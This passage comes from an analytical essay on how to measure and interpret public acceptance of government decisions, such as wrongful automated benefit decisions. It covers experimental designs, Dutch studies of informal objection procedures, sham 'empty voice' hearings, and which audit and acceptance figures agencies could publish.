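With 100 people per office and a similarity of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the factor is about three, so the 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 400 from unrelated people. Adding offices helps more than surveying more people in the same offices.

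The same method could test the effect of compensation. The survey of Dutch parents could not show the effect of the €30,000 payments, because parents who had received money differed from those still waiting. If a government can process only 500 claims a month, it could give priority to people in urgent need and draw lots for the order of the rest. Researchers could then compare people who have been paid with similar people who are still waiting.

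Delaying the new process in some offices is acceptable only if the agency cannot change every office at once, or does not yet know whether the new process is better. The waiting offices must keep their existing reviews. If those reviews are unlawful, the agency should replace them everywhere immediately.

### Changing the letter or the explanation

It is easier to randomise a letter than a hearing. An agency can test two changes at once by sending four versions of its notice, with or without specific reasons and with or without a follow-up call from an official. Suppose that 500 people get each version and that average acceptance is as follows:

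| | No call | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reasons | 30 | 33 |
| Specific reasons | 32 | 39 |

Specific reasons add two points without a call and six with one, so the call seems to make the reasons more useful. Separate experiments on reasons and on calls could have missed this.

An experiment measures the effect of being assigned a version of the appeal or remedy, but people may not receive the version they were assigned. Amsterdam's procedure required officials to phone people whose applications they refused. Of the 19 objectors whom Bertling and van Waveren interviewed, ten had heard only by letter. Six had also spoken to someone by phone, and three of them had made the contact themselves. If officials in an experiment make only some of the calls, researchers should still compare everyone assigned a call with everyone who wasn't. Comparing only the people officials reached would mix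 the effect of the call with existing differences between people who answer the phone and people who don't.

Most people interviewed had found the letter clear enough, but disagreed with the reason for the refusal or with the rules. One wondered whether anyone had read the documents they had sent. Simpler wording might do little for someone like that, but a letter that lists the documents and what the official concluded from each would be worth testing. The 19 interviewees had volunteered after getting a letter from the city, so their complaints can be used to find ideas to test, but not to estimate how common the problems are.

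Every version of the letter must contain all the information the law requires, including the deadline and how to appeal, though researchers may add to it. They also need to count appeals, because a reassuring letter could raise acceptance partly by discouraging people with good cases from appealing.

### Separating being heard from winning

If phone hearings raise acceptance, it may be because people feel that someone listened, or because reviewers find more errors and more people win. Comparing only people who lost is misleading, even in a randomised experiment, because although none of them got what they wanted, the hearing affects who loses.

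Suppose that researchers randomly give 1,000 appellants a phone hearing and another 1,000 a written review. With a phone hearing 60% win, compared with 40% in writing. If nobody would win in writing but lose by phone, each group contains three kinds of people:

| Kind of appellant | People in each group | Written review | Phone hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would win either way | 400 | Wins | Wins |
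| Would win only by phone | 200 | Loses | Wins |
| Would lose either way | 400 | Loses | Loses |

The 400 people who lose by phone are all people who would lose either way. The 600 who lose in writing include another 200 who had winnable cases. Suppose that average acceptance is 30 among losers after a phone hearing and 24 among losers after a written review. The hearing may have helped people by six points. But perhaps the 200 with winnable cases knew that the agency was wrong, and averaged only 12. The other 400 would then average 30, since:

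(200 × 12 + 400 × 30) ÷ 600 = 24

In that case, the hearing did nothing for people who would lose either way. The same answers fit both stories.

Principal stratification sorts people by what would happen to them under each procedure, instead of by what did happen. Greiner and Pattanayak used it to distinguish Go-Getters from Regulars. To isolate the effect of being heard, researchers would have to compare the two groups only among people who would lose under either procedure, or only among people who would win under either. They can't identify all of these people, because each person goes through only one procedure. They can give a range of possible effects, or use facts about the cases to predict who belongs where, but the prediction may be poor.

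If researchers survey appellants after the hearing but before the decision, the result cannot yet have affected their answers, although a friendly reviewer may have raised their hopes. Researchers could also wait until the decision is final and then randomly choose whether an official explains it by phone or only by letter. Since the call can't change the result, they can fairly compare people who lost and got a call with people who lost and got only a letter. But this tests the explanation rather than the appeal, and people may value a conversation less when it comes too late to influence anything, as Lind, Kanfer and Earley found with the students who spoke only after the work target was fixed.

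An agency choosing between phone and written reviews may need only the total effect on all appellants, which combines the effects of being heard and of winning. Separating these effects matters when an agency claims that its hearings help even those who lose.

### Dutch studies of informal contact

The Dutch government has tried to make objections less formal. Under a programme that began in 2008, officials phoned people soon after they objected, or before sending them an unfavourable decision, to talk through the problem and look for a solution. Herweijer and Lunsing (2011), in *Hoe beleven burgers de bezwaarprocedure?*, compared three studies of how people experienced formal and informal procedures:

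| Study | Formal procedure | Informal procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 376 people who mostly objected to municipal decisions | 68% negative | not studied |
| 385 people in the informal programme | not studied | 77% satisfied |
| 1,061 people who objected to property tax decisions | Grade 6 out of 10 | Grade 7 out of 10 |

The contrast between 68% negative and 77% satisfied comes from separate studies of different people and agencies, so the procedure may not explain all of it. Officials also tended to use the formal procedure for disputes about principles, in which both sides had little room to give way. The informal approach led slightly more often to a full or partial win, so the one-point difference in the property tax study could partly reflect better results and not only better conversations. Herweijer and Lunsing used a five-step scale for judging research designs, from a comparison made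 only after the event at the bottom to a randomised experiment with measurements before and after at the top.

They also concluded that informal contact would more often lead people to accept the outcome. This is plausible, but the figures above measure satisfaction with the procedure, not acceptance of the outcome.

Van den Bos, van der Velden and Lind (2014), in *On the Role of Perceived Procedural Justice in Citizens’ Reactions to Government*, came closer to measuring acceptance. They asked 464 people in the informal programme whether officials had been polite and respectful and had let them give their views. People who rated their treatment as fairer were more satisfied with the outcome (a coefficient of 0.37), had more trust that both sides would keep to their agreement (0.45), and expected better contact with the government in future (0.41). But none of these measures covered whether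 people accepted the decision or thought the agency had the right to make it.

Among people whose cases remained unresolved, the expected grade for how officials had handled the case was 4.9 out of 10 when fairness ratings were moderately high and 7.3 when they were very high. This fits the idea that fair treatment matters when people don't get what they want, but it doesn't show that officials could raise the grade by being more polite. People with less serious problems may have given both higher fairness ratings and higher grades, and van den Bos and colleagues warn that their data are mainly correlational, with many missing answers.

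The tax authority's results allow a more direct comparison. Among 228 people, those whom officials had phoned as part of the programme did not report significantly fairer treatment than those in the formal procedure. In both groups, people who felt more fairly treated tended to be more satisfied. Esaiasson's experiments found a similar gap between the effects of actual and perceived procedures. The call may have had no measurable effect on perceived fairness because ratings averaged 4.43 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Another possible reason is that the tax officials had to take part, while most officials elsewhere in the programme had volunteered and may have been more enthusiastic.

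Officials in the main programme were also more likely than the people they had phoned to think a case was resolved. An evaluation that relied on officials' reports would therefore have overstated the programme's success.

In a later experiment, starting in June 2023, Amsterdam randomly assigned some objections to a committee of outsiders, while its own officials continued to handle the rest. Council members had asked whether such a committee could help restore trust between the city and its residents. In interviews directly after the hearings, Marseille and colleagues asked 134 objectors about their experience and their trust in the procedure and the city. The city had not yet decided on their objections, which helps separate the effect of being heard from the effect of winning. The researchers also compared results, delays and costs.

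The city assigned cases at random, but the comparison covers only people who had a hearing. If the prospect of facing outsiders encouraged some people to attend and put others off, the two groups of attendees could differ. With 134 people split evenly, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation, which is much larger than most of the procedural effects in the Swedish experiments. Marseille and colleagues also seem optimistic in thinking their sample good enough to generalise to all objections in Amsterdam. The departments in the experiment received about 17,000 of the city's more than 160,000 objections in 2023, and most of the others concerned parking and local taxes.

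Only 30 people answered the later phone interview, which took place at least a month after the hearing and generally after the procedure was over. To find out whether the committee changed acceptance, the city would have to follow everyone whose objection it assigned to either route, including people who skipped the hearing, and ask them about the decision after they received it.

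## Interpreting the result when acceptance and correctness disagree

Suppose an agency tests phone hearings in a sound experiment, surveys nearly everyone it harmed, and finds that acceptance rose from 40% to 50%. This is good news if the agency decided correctly about the people who were persuaded, but if it decided wrongly, it has persuaded them to accept a loss they should never have had. The survey answers look the same in both cases, so independent auditors have to check the decisions, and researchers have to match each audit result to that person's answers.

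### What an auditor should count as wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways a decision can be correct. It is normatively correct if it matches the truth about the person, as when a school fails only students who cheated. It is epistemically correct if it follows from the information about the person and from the risk of error the institution has chosen to run.

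Suppose that 80% of claimants with records like Ana's have committed fraud, and that the agency stops a benefit whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 70%. If Ana is honest, stopping her benefit is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. The agency would punish 20 honest people among every 100 such claimants while following its own rule. Auditors who only checked whether staff had used the score properly would find no errors, but they should count the decision about Ana as wrong because the facts did not support it.

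Both standards take the institution's own principles for granted, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, so auditors also have to compare the rule with the law. Robodebt's software averaged people's incomes as officials intended, but the resulting debts were unlawful.

### Four combinations

The table includes only decisions that remain in force after any appeal, because someone who has won her money back may well accept how the agency treated her in the end.

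| Decision | Acceptance | Case | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | Nadia agrees that she owes the debt, and an auditor confirms the overtime she forgot to report | Keep the procedure and go on auditing |
| Correct | Low | A Dutch parent must repay €10,000 because she fell €300 short on her own share of the costs | Find out whether she objects to the facts, her treatment or the rule |
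| Wrong | Low | A South African applicant loses the relief grant because the software counted a loan as income, and appeals month after month | Pay the grant, and check everyone who failed the same test |
| Wrong | High | A Post Office branch manager covers a shortfall that exists only in the Horizon software, and blames himself | Tell him, repay him, and find out what convinced him |

When few people accept an agency's correct decisions, rewriting its letters helps if they misunderstood the reasons. But many Dutch parents had good grounds to object to the rule itself. An auditor who checked their cases in 2018 would have had to call the repayment demands correct, because the highest court still upheld the rule. The parents' objections would have been better evidence about the rule than the audit. Low acceptance doesn't always call for action, though. Someone who knowingly hid his income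 may never accept the demand, and the agency has done enough if it gave him reasons and a fair hearing.

Wrong decisions that people accept are the most worrying, because nobody complains about them. The Post Office told some branch managers that no one else was having such problems, and some came to doubt their own bookkeeping and covered the false shortfalls from their savings. An institution can't wait for people like this to appeal. It should also expect acceptance to fall once it admits the error, because people who had blamed themselves will learn that the institution was at fault.

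### How a fair-seeming procedure can win people over

People may accept a wrong decision because they don't know the facts or because the procedure persuades them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a settlement conference in an American injury case. The lawyers had worked out a sum, but the plaintiff's lawyer doubted that she would accept it without a chance to speak in court. So the judge put on his robe and let her give her account from the witness chair of an otherwise empty courtroom. She then agreed to the settlement.

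MacCoun worries that authorities can use respect and a chance to speak as an easy way to distract people from unfair results. He compares this with a 1952 essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman about con artists who "cool the mark out" by helping the victim get used to the loss so that he goes home quietly. Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did something similar.

Institutions have a financial motive to do this. MacCoun cites a survey by Lind and colleagues of 996 people who had been fired or laid off. Whether they sued was more strongly related to how the employer treated them at the time than to how much they could expect to win. Lind and colleagues estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal if workers had seen their treatment as honest and respectful. An employer might get much of that saving by being honest or by only appearing to be.

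In the main experiment on empty voice, by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, speaking too late to change a work target still made the procedure seem fairer to students. It also made them feel they had more control, although the experimenter had told them plainly that the decision was final. The researchers warned that the effect would be even more likely where a decision-maker hides that people's views make no difference.

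In another study that MacCoun reviews, people in lawsuits with real money at stake could accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Their decision was more closely related to how fair they thought the hearing was (a coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). This doesn't prove that the hearings misled them, because they, unlike the students, could reasonably treat a careful hearing as a sign of a sound award.

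Empty explanations can work too. In a well-known 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people at a copying machine to let her go first:

| Reason given | Agreed when she had 5 pages | Agreed when she had 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| A real reason, that she was in a rush | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a larger one. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test on a nutrition app with 30 participants, and empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. But little is at stake in a dietary tip or five pages at a copier. Someone who has lost her rent money will probably read the explanation more closely. Still, MacCoun cites experiments by Diane Kappen and Nyla Branscombe as evidence that members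 of disadvantaged groups readily accept empty explanations for their position, so high stakes may not stop everybody from accepting them.

MacCoun also points out that adjusting to a loss one can't change may be healthy. That is a reason not to criticise a claimant who has accepted a wrong decision, but it doesn't entitle the agency to keep her money.

### Why a sham can backfire

People sometimes see through an empty procedure and react worse than if nobody had asked for their views, which psychologists call the frustration effect. In experiments published in 1979, the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues gave some participants a say over their pay and then underpaid them. Having a say generally made participants less dissatisfied with unfair pay. But when they learned that a peer also thought the pay unfair, participants with a say could become more dissatisfied than those without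 one.

One possible cause is disappointment. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having a voice makes people expect to get what they want. A claimant who has explained her payslips to a friendly reviewer may therefore take a second refusal harder than someone who never had a hearing.

In a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare institution, opportunities to give an opinion did less to encourage people to speak up if they thought their manager ignored what they said. So people do respond when they notice that a consultation is a sham. But the managers admitted to ignoring staff views slightly more than employees suspected, which suggests that some sham consultations went unnoticed. The survey was correlational, and only 14 managers answered it.

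Researchers have found that a fair process improves people's reactions far more often than they have found frustration effects, which Lind and Tyler concluded in 1988 were rare. These effects may be more common after a wrongful automated decision, because many of the people affected have proof that the agency was wrong, have a lot to lose, and get the same standard reply several times. Software also makes the same mistake about thousands of people, who can find one another online and, like Folger's participants, learn that others share their opinion. But a polite, empty review could easily persuade an isolated claimant who isn't sure what she earned three years ago.

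An average can hide opposite reactions to a sham review. If the review raises acceptance by 10 points among people who are unsure and lowers it by 10 among an equal number who have proof, the average will not change. Frustrated people may also stop answering the agency's letters, which would make the review look successful among those who still reply.

### Appeals that cannot change the result

Since people don't reliably detect a sham, researchers have to examine the procedure itself. MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it works. For example, a survey could ask appellants how likely they thought their evidence was to change the decision. If the average answer is 40% but, according to the agency's records, such evidence changes 2% of decisions, then appellants greatly overestimate the effect of their evidence, however fair they think the appeal is.

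Stewart counts an appeal that formally exists as a failure if it has unrealistic standards or cannot lead to a remedy. Explanations can also be just for show. In four of the lawsuits Stewart collected, the organisation had given a detailed explanation but the challengers never got evidence to test it, and all four failed. Among people who did get evidence, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference, with 94% succeeding after a detailed explanation and 94% after none. Four cases are very few, Stewart classified all the lawsuits alone, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. The pattern still gives agencies a reason to test whether their explanations help anyone win.

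In a 2016 case that Stewart discusses, Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS in sentencing him. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis knew his score was high, but he couldn't check how the tool had weighed the facts about him or compare himself with other defendants. The state's supreme court allowed the use of the score anyway.

To judge whether an explanation is more than theatre, researchers can ask whether it would help someone find evidence that justifies reversing the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods reveal at most that a model makes errors somewhere among similar cases. They identify three kinds of evidence that do justify a reversal:

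- The file contains false information, such as another person's wages, and correcting it would change the decision.
- The institution overlooked a fact that settles the matter, such as a hospital record proving that the claimant could not have attended an appointment.
- Other models with equally good support reach a different decision about the same person.

A claimant who sees her whole file can find the first two, but usually only the institution or an outside expert can discover the third. Stewart would let people ask "what if" questions of a copy of the system, much as Huang and Grote suggest. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, past the cut-off of 0.60. The employer would have to justify the difference. Stewart would limit access to licensed representatives in fraud detection, where open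 access might help people cheat.

An appeal can also serve one purpose but not another. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms and publishes its reasons. Abiri accepts that such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can't justify a private company's power to set the rules for public speech. Similarly, a tribunal may correct the income recorded for a claimant but have no power over a rule that averages everyone's income.

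### Should perceived legitimacy be a target?

Abiri wants regulators to make perceived legitimacy an explicit aim for AI, since accuracy alone does not produce it. Police forces already have a similar aim, given the shift towards earning public trust that Tyler et al. (2015) describe.

Harmed people also know things that officials don't, such as what they earned, whether the letter arrived and how the official spoke to them, and they may notice a bad rule years before a court does. They can also value different things. MacCoun helped evaluate a New Jersey programme that sent smaller car-accident claims to quick, informal arbitration hearings. The state wanted to save court time, but the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45% because people wanted a hearing. They rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money. The programme failed by the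 state's measure of efficiency, but it gave people a hearing, which they wanted and could not get from a private settlement.

Critics reply that reasons, rights and accuracy make a decision legitimate, whatever people think of it. The psychologist Dennis Fox, whom MacCoun quotes, warned of a "legitimacy trap" in which researchers assume that more legitimacy is good because it produces more compliance. Tyler holds that procedural justice research is neutral about whether people ought to be more or less satisfied with the authorities. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), a law review article, distinguishes between the legitimacy a justice system gains through fair procedures and its moral credibility, meaning its reputation for just results. It gives priority to moral credibility in the uncommon cases where a system can effectively pursue only one. But moral credibility is also a perception,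 so measuring it can't replace an audit.

A target would be risky, as an invented comparison shows. Suppose auditors review decisions about 400 people and find 300 correct and 100 wrong, and the agency tries two kinds of hearing. For simplicity, neither hearing changes any decision.

| Procedure | Acceptance of 300 correct decisions | Acceptance of 100 wrong decisions | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
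| Written review | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Hearing that reassures everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hearing that shows people their files | 55% | 20% | 46% |

The hearing that helps people tell whether the agency was right is better than the reassuring one, both because it informs them and because the 80 people who now reject a wrong decision can challenge it. A manager with an acceptance target would still choose the reassuring hearing. Researchers should report the difference in acceptance between correct and wrong decisions, which here is zero for the first two procedures and 35 points for the third. A procedure that raises acceptance equally for both kinds of decision may persuade people without informing them.

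The critics are right about targets, but their arguments don't justify ignoring what harmed people think. An agency should investigate low acceptance as it would any other sign of a fault, and should never treat high acceptance as a reason to leave an error uncorrected. It can set targets for things it controls. Abiri recommends reviews with published timelines, access to the system for reviewers, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. For instance, an agency could commit to repairing 95% of known errors within 60 days, a target it couldn't meet through sympathetic communication alone.

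### What to publish

A single acceptance rate leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to interpret it. Using the results of the earlier examples, the invented agency that stopped 10,000 people's benefits could publish this:

| Item | Published result |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, from an independent audit | 19.5% of the 10,000 (16% to 23% with sampling error) |
| Wrong decisions still in force | 13.5%, or about 1,350 people |
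| Acceptance among people who won an appeal | 70% |
| Acceptance among people who lost an appeal | 20% |
| Acceptance among people who never appealed | 12.7% to 19.3% |
| Acceptance in the whole harmed population | 16.4% to 22.4% (13% to 27% with sampling error) |
| People whose views remain unknown | 6% |

The 13.5% consists of errors among people who never appealed. It is calculated as if the agency decided every appeal correctly, so auditors should check some appeals too. The agency should also publish acceptance separately for correct and wrong decisions. A random audit of 300 files that finds 45 errors is too small for this, so the auditors would need to check more.

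Researchers should report the same figures for each group that the system might treat differently, such as ethnic minorities or disabled people. Equal acceptance doesn't imply equal treatment. If 30% of each of two groups accept their decisions, but the agency was wrong about 5% of one group and 25% of the other, the second group has a serious problem that the acceptance rates would not show. A group with a better opinion of an institution doesn't necessarily get better treatment from it, either. MacCoun cites an American survey in which lower-income African Americans were less likely than higher-income ones to see the courts as biased. If a group is too small for its figures to be published safely, researchers can combine data from several years.

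Readers also need to know who ran and paid for the survey, who wrote the questions, and whether the agency could delay or change the report. The published report on the survey of Dutch parents disclosed that the recovery agency's own staff had made the calls, so readers could better judge the survey.

Before anyone sees the data, the agency should state what result would count as failure. For example, it could count its redress as a failure if more than 5% of decisions still in force are wrong, or if acceptance rises only among people with wrong decisions. For an experiment on hearings, it should name the smallest gain that would matter, say five points, and call the hearings a failure if the whole range of likely effects is below that gain. An estimated gain of three points with a range from 0.4 to 5.6 would then be inconclusive, and the agency could not present it as a success. The agency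 in the table, with 13.5% of its decisions wrong and still in force, would have failed the 5% test even if everyone had accepted them.
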